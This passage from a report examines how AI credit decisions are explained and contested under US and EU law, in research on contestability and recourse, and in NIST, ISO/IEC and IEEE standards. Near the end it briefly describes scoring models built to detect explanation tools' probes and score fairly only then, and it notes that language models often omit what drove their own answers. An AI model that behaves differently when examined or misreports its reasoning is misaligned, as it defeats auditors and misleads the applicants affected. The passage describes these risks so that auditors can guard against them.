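ECOA already provides much of that guarantee, and a guide for examiners can't repeal it. The charge of inconsistency is also hard to reconcile with the instruction in the framework's opening pages that examiners not treat AI as a separate category. The call for independent audits is stronger, because refused applicants can't tell from their letters whether the stated reasons are true, and a framework without enforceable standards doesn't require banks to let anyone else check.

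According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. This goes beyond the federal duty to give reasons. An applicant whose letter says "missed payments" could then see which payments the bank thinks she missed. Participants in the UK regulator's experiment usually caught incorrect data, but they had the correct record in front of them. Real applicants have to know their own records, though most people know whether they had a loan with a given bank.

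### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. When such a decision is allowed, the person can express their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human review. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this includes a right to an explanation of the individual decision, and the EU's Court of Justice has settled part of the question in two cases about credit scores.

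SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that only the banks made decisions. If the Court had accepted this, an applicant could have been left without an explanation of her score, because the bank that owed her one didn't know how the score worked and the agency had no duty to tell her.

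Before that ruling, the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Pikamäe, had said that the information given to a person should include the method of calculating the score and "the reasons for a certain result". *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) quotes his view. National courts had often required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor matters across all cases. These would be enough for the lender's points score, because a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 30 points. They might not be enough for a more complex model, where income could carry half the weight overall while one applicant's credit history decided her case.

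The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

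The ruling requires both explainability and comprehensibility. The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a simple story that isn't true of the model is not enough. The Court also rejected formulas, which means that even a true account is inadequate if the customer can't follow it. The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of 80,000 dollars you would have reached 520 points". Fresz and colleagues, writing before the ruling, thought counterfactuals should be supplemented with the importance of each feature, because counterfactuals alone reveal very little about how the model reached its decision. They also warn that few explanation methods guarantee a correct result, and suggest comparing several methods and letting people object to an explanation as well as to a decision.

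The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has also applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. A lender could argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply because a loan officer made the real decision. Górski points out that the directive applies more easily, because automated processing only has to be "involved".

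Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people seriously affected by a high-risk AI system also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive applies instead.

Those words can also be read more narrowly, since they displace Article 86 only to the extent that another law provides the same right. The Consumer Credit Directive excludes mortgages and most loans above 100,000 euros. If a bank officer refuses a mortgage after considering an AI score among many other factors, and does not draw strongly on the score, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply either. Article 86 could then provide the applicant's only right to an explanation. Górski's conclusion is therefore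 persuasive for ordinary consumer loans but probably does not hold for all credit.

### Errors near the applicant

The GDPR gives applicants a right to contest automated decisions but hardly specifies what makes a challenge successful. Freiesleben and colleagues propose definitions based on the lender's own standards. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of repayment for people with her features *x*, and let τ be the probability above which the lender is willing to lend. The lender doesn't know *p*, so it uses a model's estimate, *p̂*. It may not know *x* either, because its record of her, *x̃*, may contain errors.

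| Decision | The lender approves if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > τ |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying and the lender requires 80%. If she would in fact have repaid, refusing her was normatively wrong but epistemically correct. She can hardly prove the normative error, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never got. Applicants can usually only realistically contest an epistemic error, meaning that the lender misjudged what their features showed.

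Many researchers expected explanations to expose such errors. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions) trained on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. That seems absurd, because asking for slightly more shouldn't make someone a better borrower.

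If the two applications deserve the same decision, the tree got one of them wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. Perhaps she deserved the smaller loan, or perhaps the tree should have refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model makes a wrong decision for some set of features within a small distance of hers.

They prove by example that a refusal can be correct even when a tiny difference in the applicant would have led to a loan. Suppose applicants have a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5. An applicant with *x* = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender correctly refuses her. An applicant with *x* = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan, which is a mistake because the true probability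 is still below the threshold.

A LIME explanation supports even less. If it shows that asking for more money raises her chances of approval, it may reveal that the model's probabilities are wrong for some applications similar to hers, but not that any decision is wrong. The expectation behind the complaint can also be mistaken. For example, a lender may have a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

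The absurd example doesn't show how often such cases occur, because Freiesleben and colleagues picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants and deliberately overfit the tree by letting it grow without limit. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70%. But the logical point doesn't depend on the tree's quality.

Explanations are still more useful to applicants than this result may suggest. If a letter lists two missed payments and the applicant missed none, she knows where to look for the error. If a faithful explanation shows that the lender counted her sex against her, she may have a legal claim even if the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside such ethical and legal objections and ask only when a lender should reverse a decision by its own standards.

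### Evidence against the decision itself

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, and 60 of them would refuse her while 40 would approve. If her features warrant approval, 60 of the models are wrong about her. If they warrant refusal, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, that chance is at least

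min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse).

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to applicants. But the formula ignores whether the lender's model is in the majority or the minority. If 99 of the 100 models would approve an applicant and the lender uses the one that refuses her, the figure is only 1%, although she has a far better case than the applicant with 40%. A refused applicant should see how many models would approve her and how many would refuse. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a refusal was right, because models trained on the same past loans can share the same mistake. A lender could also reply that somebody has to decide borderline cases, and that approving everyone its models disagree about would amount to lowering its threshold.

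Incorrect data is a much stronger ground for challenging a refusal. Suppose an applicant earns 45,000 dollars and the lender's record shows one missed payment, so she scores 515 points and is refused. The missed payment belongs to another person with the same name. Without it, she scores 545 points and the lender's model approves her, so the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting the model it relies on.

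But an error doesn't always change the decision. If one of the two missed payments recorded for the applicant with 450 points is false, correcting it raises her score to 480, and she is still refused. To find this out, she needs to see her data and learn what the model would do with the corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access and would limit it to a small number of relevant queries. A lender might worry that people could copy its model with enough queries, so a limit makes sense for both sides.

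The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which concerns something the model never considered. Suppose that of 100 applicants with the same record, 70 would repay, so a lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment refuses them all. Twenty of them have savings larger than the loan, and 19 of those 20 would repay. If an applicant proves that she has such savings, the lender should approve her, because her chance of repaying is 95%. The earlier refusal was correct given her record alone.

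In practice, the lender may have no data on how savings affect repayment, so it can't calculate the 95%. The applicant then has to persuade a person that her savings matter, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the result is often a negotiation. A right to human review is therefore valuable here, as long as the reviewer can depart from the score.

They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This holds if the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment, but it can fail at the higher thresholds that lenders use. Suppose 200 applicants look alike and 170 of them would repay. At a threshold of 80%, the lender approves them all and makes 30 bad loans. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 100. In the first group 95 would repay, and in the second 75 would. The lender now refuses the second group,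 which leaves five bad loans and 75 wrongful refusals, or 80 errors instead of 30. The lender is still better off, because each bad loan costs it four times as much as a wrongful refusal. But for applicants as a group, more evidence can mean more wrongful refusals. An applicant who chooses what to submit avoids this risk, because she can withhold unfavorable evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this. Their argument is strongest for incorrect data, because the regulation requires companies to correct inaccuracies, and for overruling evidence, because people may express their point of view. It is weakest for predictive multiplicity, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns the procedure actually applied to a person's data, not alternative models that the lender didn't use.

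They acknowledge that lenders would have to train extra models, expose some proprietary information and read what applicants send in. But they think that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a lender that can't supply it should ask whether to automate the decision at all.

### Explanation or justification?

Górski objects to technical explanations for a different reason. Developers designed them to find faults in their own models, and he argues that they give a consumer who was refused credit nothing she can act on. If a lender hands her a list of weights, it complies with the law in form only, and he calls this a "regulatory fiction". He thinks the law should entitle her to a justification that sets out the facts of her case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and explains how they support the decision.

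Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give reasons based on the law, not to report her passing moods or which neurons fired while she was deciding. He adds that a Polish judge who consults an expert can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from an agency shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by pointing to the score.

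A technical explanation for the applicant with 450 points might be "income, −35; missed payments, −60", measured against an applicant with 545 points. To justify its decision, the bank might tell her that the repayments would take 30% of her income, that it must check whether borrowers can afford their loans, and that it considers 30% too much for someone with recent missed payments. She can understand this justification and answer it, for example by showing that she lives rent-free.

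But if the bank's model never calculated that percentage and refused her mainly because of her postcode, the letter would still be clear and its argument might even be sound, yet her answer about the rent would achieve nothing. Górski's comparison with judges is weaker than it looks, because nothing holds a lender to the reasons in its letter the way a judge is held to the reasons in a ruling. A higher court can overturn a ruling that the judge's stated reasons don't support, and lawyers can cite those reasons in later cases.

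An auditor could make that check by looking for applicants with the same 30% and similar missed payments whom the bank accepted. If there are many, the bank doesn't follow the rule stated in its letter. If there are none, and the model refuses everyone who meets those conditions, then meeting them guarantees refusal. The justification then contains an abductive explanation, which states facts that are enough to determine the model's output. A justification that passes this test therefore adds to a faithful explanation rather than replacing it.

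Fresz and colleagues also reject the idea that decisions by machines need no better explanation than decisions by people. They argue that the law doesn't require equal treatment of the two, and that if better explanations are technically possible for algorithms, there is no reason to do without them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports each side on one point. The Court agreed with Górski that a formula isn't enough, but it asked for the principles actually applied, and a defense constructed afterwards may not contain them.

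Some evidence supports Górski's complaint about technical explanations. He cites studies in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of common explanation tools, although they were looking at marked passages of text, not loan decisions. In the UK regulator's experiment, people who saw more of an algorithm's logic were worse at noticing that the logic was bad. But neither result shows that justifications would work better. Górski describes a justification as persuasive, and a persuasive defense of a wrongful refusal could discourage people from challenging it. He suggests that language models could write justifications from the output of explanation tools, with added logical rules because the models can invent facts. Because language models often leave out what determined their own answers, a lender would have to check the justifications against the scoring model.

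Górski is right, however, that the true reason for a credit decision can still be a bad one. A letter that gives "postcode" as the reason doesn't tell the applicant why where she lives should count against her. If lenders also had to justify the factors they name, she could dispute the justification.

### Can the applicant change the outcome?

Many refused applicants have no error to contest and want to qualify next time. A list of reasons makes this seem possible, but sometimes nothing they could realistically do would change the model's decision. In 2023, Kothari, Ustun and colleagues introduced recourse verification, a test for such cases.

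A test for recourse starts from what an applicant can change. Her age only goes up, a past default stays on record for a fixed time, and her income can rise only so far in a year. The combinations of features she could attain within these limits are her reachable set. The tester runs the model on each one, without needing to see inside it. She has recourse if the model approves at least one combination; otherwise, no change she can make will get her approved.

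Suppose the applicant with 450 points could raise her income from 10,000 dollars to at most 15,000 within two years. The score counts only payments missed in the past two years, so her two missed payments would stop counting by then. Even with the higher income and no missed payments, she would score 500 + 15 = 515 points, five short of the pass mark, so nothing she could do in those two years would get her approved. A letter that gave "missed payments" as a reason would be true, but she could pay every bill on time for two years and still be refused. The applicant with 515 points would pass with 545 once her one missed payment stopped counting.

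One approved combination of feature values proves that recourse exists, but proving that it doesn't exist requires checking every combination. With many features there may be too many to check, and a random sample in which the model refuses everything doesn't prove that it would refuse the rest. Monotonicity can help, because if a lender has proved that higher income and fewer missed payments never lower the score, the computer only has to check the best combination.

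Kothari and colleagues applied the method to consumer finance datasets and found that models can unintentionally give some people fixed refusals. The number of people affected depends on the assumed limits on what applicants can change. If the applicant with 450 points could reach 20,000 dollars instead of 15,000, she would have recourse. In 2024, Cheon, Ustun and colleagues showed that refusal letters based on SHAP or LIME can name features that applicants could change without improving the outcome, and can give reasons even when no action could change the refusal. This fits FinRegLab's earlier finding that a few realistic changes were often not enough to get approval for applicants whom complex models had refused.

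A fixed refusal isn't always wrong. Someone with a very low income may be unable to repay a loan whatever else she does, and approving her could leave her worse off. But before using a model, the lender can run the test to find out which groups would be refused whatever they did, and decide whether there is a good reason to refuse them. It can also tell an applicant that nothing she does this year will help, so she doesn't waste effort trying.

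Recourse can also be too easy. The German applicant could have obtained her loan by asking for 38 more, which would have made her no more likely to repay. For Freiesleben and colleagues, genuine recourse changes both the decision and the outcome it is meant to predict, so the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. Recourse verification checks only the decision. To learn whether the recommended steps also make people more likely to repay, a lender would have to lend to those who followed them and record who repaid.

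## What do the technical standards ask for?

The laws on credit decisions entitle applicants to true reasons, but rarely prescribe a way to test whether those reasons are true. Technical standards could supply such tests. A standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, methods or requirements, so that a buyer, an auditor and a regulator mean the same thing by a word like "explainable". Organizations usually follow standards voluntarily, though a law or contract can require one. Unlike the reporting guidelines for clinical studies or the FDA's rules for medical software, many standards apply across sectors, so one standard can cover both the chest-scan reader and the loan scorer.

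### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute. Its main account of explainability comes from Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that some AI systems don't need explanations, and propose four principles for those that do:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for how it works.
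- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The NIST principles by Phillips and colleagues separate comprehensibility ("meaningful") from faithfulness ("explanation accuracy"). A refusal letter that blames low income when missed payments drove the score satisfies the explanation principle, which sets no standard of quality. The letter is also meaningful if the applicant understands it, but it fails on explanation accuracy. An accurate list of 2,000 weights meets the explanation accuracy principle but is not meaningful to the applicant. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which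 is whether the output is right.

The knowledge limits principle is closer to reliability. "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a program that identifies birds. If the program receives a picture of an apple, or of a bird too blurry to identify, it should explain the problem instead of naming a species. Similarly, a program that reads chest scans should decline to diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray of a knee.

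Researchers can test whether an explanation is meaningful by asking people to predict the system's output (forward simulation) or to say how the output would change if an input changed. They can test an explanation's accuracy by deleting features or randomizing the model's weights. Phillips and colleagues list these methods but don't require any or set a passing score. They don't discuss how to test knowledge limits because they knew of too little research on the subject.

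They also considered people as a benchmark. Their review found that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable, and that most kinds of explanation forensic scientists give juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand. Requiring an AI to explain itself as well as a person does would therefore be a low standard.

### NIST's risk framework

In January 2023, NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include "valid and reliable", "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". The framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in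 light of its purpose. The definitions of explainability and interpretability don't require the representation or the stated meaning to be accurate.

Under the framework, organizations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of their evidence. They should also involve independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, which adds an element of verifiability. But each organization chooses its own tests and decides how much risk to tolerate.

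### The ISO/IEC vocabulary and explainability documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish AI standards together. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, is a vocabulary and sets no tests or pass marks. It defines reliability as consistent intended behavior and results, and verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets specified requirements. It includes comprehensibility in explainability, since an explainable system must be able to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand.

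ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), also combines explainability with comprehensibility. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behavior, which at least requires someone to specify the audience.

A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft allowed an explainable system to give either of two kinds of reasons for a decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Under the draft, a lender could therefore call its credit scorer explainable if it gave applicants a good defense of each refusal, even if that defense didn't describe how the model reached it. Such a defense may help a loan officer check a decision, but it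 would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes. Buyers of an "explainable" system therefore need to know which kind of reason it gives.

The draft also defines behavioral accuracy, which is how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is weaker than faithfulness. Suppose a model refuses everyone from one postcode, where all applicants earn less than $20,000, while applicants from everywhere else earn more. An explanation based on income would match every decision but give a false reason. Phillips and colleagues cite research that makes the same point.

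TS 6254 is a guide to existing methods. It includes a section on evaluating explanations and an annex on dangers such as excessive persuasion, but it sets no minimum standard that explanations must meet.

### Robustness: ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which is one part of reliability. The first document, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal verification.

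An assessor first chooses the range of inputs to cover, called the domain, and then a property to check. Stability means the output stays the same throughout the domain, and sensitivity measures how much it varies. Relevance is how much each input affects the output. Reachability is whether a system that acts repeatedly could end up in a particular state, such as a collision.

This test is the most exact in these standards, and others with access to the network can repeat it. But the assessor still has to decide how large the domain should be and how much variation to allow.

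### Levels of transparency: IEEE 7001

IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved the standard IEEE 7001 in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. It covers transparency in autonomous systems, including software such as medical diagnosis systems. It defines transparent information as honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the people who receive it. This definition covers both faithfulness and comprehensibility.

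The standard defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 1, users receive information about how the system behaves, with examples. Level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask why the system just acted as it did, and at level 4, what it would do in another situation. At level 5, the system continuously explains its behavior and adapts to the user's needs.

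An assessor determines the level mainly by checking whether the information or function exists. A loan scorer with a "why?" button could reach level 3 without anyone measuring whether its answers are faithful or whether applicants understand them. The standard doesn't require a particular level, so the developer or customer chooses a target for each group.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including many AI-based medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these requirements fall on the provider, the organization that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank.

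Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply clear instructions that state the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain outputs, but only "where applicable". The article protects deployers such as banks and hospitals, while applicants and patients get their rights from other provisions, such as Article 86.

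Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. This comes close to requiring that a radiologist be able to check an individual output, but the article prescribes no experiment to test whether she can.

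Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but the article sets no minimum.

Before sale, the provider of a credit-scoring system can assess the system's compliance itself, but a high-risk medical device needs independent assessment.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cobalt reports that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

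The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) may also reduce the duties for medical devices, because it lets the Commission limit a requirement if product-safety law already provides equivalent protection.

### The missing European standards

Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently transparent" are open to interpretation. The EU commissions harmonized standards to support a law and intends them to make such words specific enough to apply. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

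The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC have finished one of these standards, EN 18286. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. It sets out how a company should organize its governance, documentation and control of a system over its life. It does not specify how accurate or understandable the system should be.

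The standards that would support Articles 13 to 15 are less advanced. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed those on transparency and human oversight as still in development. Public consultation on the oversight draft ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Germany's standards body. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both the accuracy and robustness projects, 16 months before the duties start to apply to credit scoring.

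Late standards were one of the official reasons for amending the Act. CEN and CENELEC have also tried to speed up the work, as their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes. If consultation on a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain problems that commenters have already pointed out.

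On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to develop the standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How the standards compare

| Document | Properties covered | What an assessor gets | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues (NIST's four principles) | Explainability and comprehensibility, separately; part of reliability | A survey of tests, with none for knowledge limits | Whoever uses the tests |
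| NIST's risk framework | All four, in general terms | Results to achieve and document | The organization |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Reliability and verification; explainability and comprehensibility combined | Definitions | Nobody, since it is a vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability and comprehensibility combined | A guide to methods | Whoever uses the methods |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness, with results that others can verify | Proofs and other tests | Whoever sets the domain and the permitted variation |
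| IEEE 7001 | Explainability and comprehensibility combined; evidence for certifiers and investigators | Levels for five groups | Whoever sets the target level |
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Reliability and comprehensibility; explainability "where applicable" | Instructions, declared accuracy and means of oversight | The provider at first, then regulators and courts |

Combining explainability and comprehensibility into one requirement makes test results harder to interpret. If a loan scorer fails the combined requirement, the lender doesn't know whether to replace its explanation tool or rewrite its letters. If the scorer passes because applicants reported that they understood their letters, the result doesn't show whether the letters were true.

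Several of the documents mainly require paperwork, and a record of how a company measured its model's accuracy doesn't show that the accuracy is high enough. A lender could have excellent procedures for testing its model and still have a bad model. But outsiders can't check a measurement without records. For example, Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model made sense only to someone who knew that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes.

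### Should standards set pass marks?

None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy, faithfulness or level of understanding. Many experts would defend this, because the right minimum depends on the use. If a standard required credit models to be 90% accurate, a model that approved everyone would pass at a lender where 5% of borrowers default, because it would be 95% accurate. A much more useful model might be 88% accurate at a lender where 16% default, and it would fail.

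Phillips and colleagues similarly argue that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its audience and purpose. A tornado alert contains almost nothing about how forecasters reached their conclusion, so it might score badly on explanation accuracy, but a short message suits a warning that many people must understand and act on quickly. An engineer looking for a fault needs much more detail.

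These are good reasons not to set one number for every use, but a standard can still require someone to set a number for each use. IEC 61508, an older cross-sector standard for electronic safety systems, has engineers analyze the risk and choose one of four safety levels, each with a maximum failure rate. For functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit ranges from one dangerous failure in 10 demands at the lowest level to one in 10,000 at the highest. By the rule of three, demonstrating the highest level by testing alone would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

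This approach would suit diagnosis better than lending, because a lender can't count its wrongful refusals. *AI ACT and Standardization* lists an ISO/IEC series on functional safety and AI as under development, so AI standards may move toward this approach.

Some minimums also make sense for every use. An explanation tool that identifies the reasons for a refusal no better than a random choice of features isn't good enough for any lender, and some tools in FinRegLab's tests did only slightly better than that. A standard could at least require tools to beat chance, and require providers to choose their other pass marks before they see the results.

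### Assessing the loan scorer

Suppose an assessor applies NIST's four principles to the lender's points score. The score starts at 500, rises by one point for each full 1,000 dollars of income, and falls by 30 for each missed payment. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 520.

She first checks that every refusal comes with reasons. To test whether the reasons are meaningful, she shows people the letter for the applicant who earns 10,000 dollars and has missed two payments, and asks whether the applicant would have got the loan by paying on time. The correct answer is no, because the applicant would have had only 510 points. If most people answer yes, the letter needs rewriting.

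To test explanation accuracy, the assessor changes the features named in the letter and runs the scorer again. Removing both missed payments should add 60 points. If the scorer were a neural network, she would also change randomly chosen features for comparison.

She should use realistic applications for this, because a dishonest lender could use a model that behaves differently when an explanation tool is examining it. Phillips and colleagues describe research on such models. LIME, for example, tests a model on altered copies of an application. These copies may not look like real applications, so a model could detect them and score them fairly while discriminating against real applicants.

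To test the knowledge limits principle, the assessor asks which applications the scorer should decline to score, and submits some. If a clerk enters an income of $4,500,000 instead of $45,000 for an applicant with no missed payments, the points scorer returns 5,000 points and approves the loan. A scorer that met the principle would flag the income for someone to check.

ISO/IEC 24029 would lead her to ask about stability. The series is written for neural networks, but the points score can illustrate the calculation. An applicant who earns 49,000 dollars and has missed one payment gets 519 points and is refused. The refusal is stable if the domain is the applicant's income plus or minus 500 dollars, because the score is always 518 or 519. It becomes unstable if the domain is widened to plus or minus 1,000 dollars, because an income of 50,000 dollars gives 520 points and an approval.

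The same decision therefore passes or fails depending on the domain. Instability isn't necessarily a fault, because any scorer with a pass mark will refuse some people who fall just short of it. To choose a sensible domain, the assessor has to find out how accurate the lender's income figures are. If they are often wrong by 1,000 dollars, the lender should confirm this applicant's income before refusing her.
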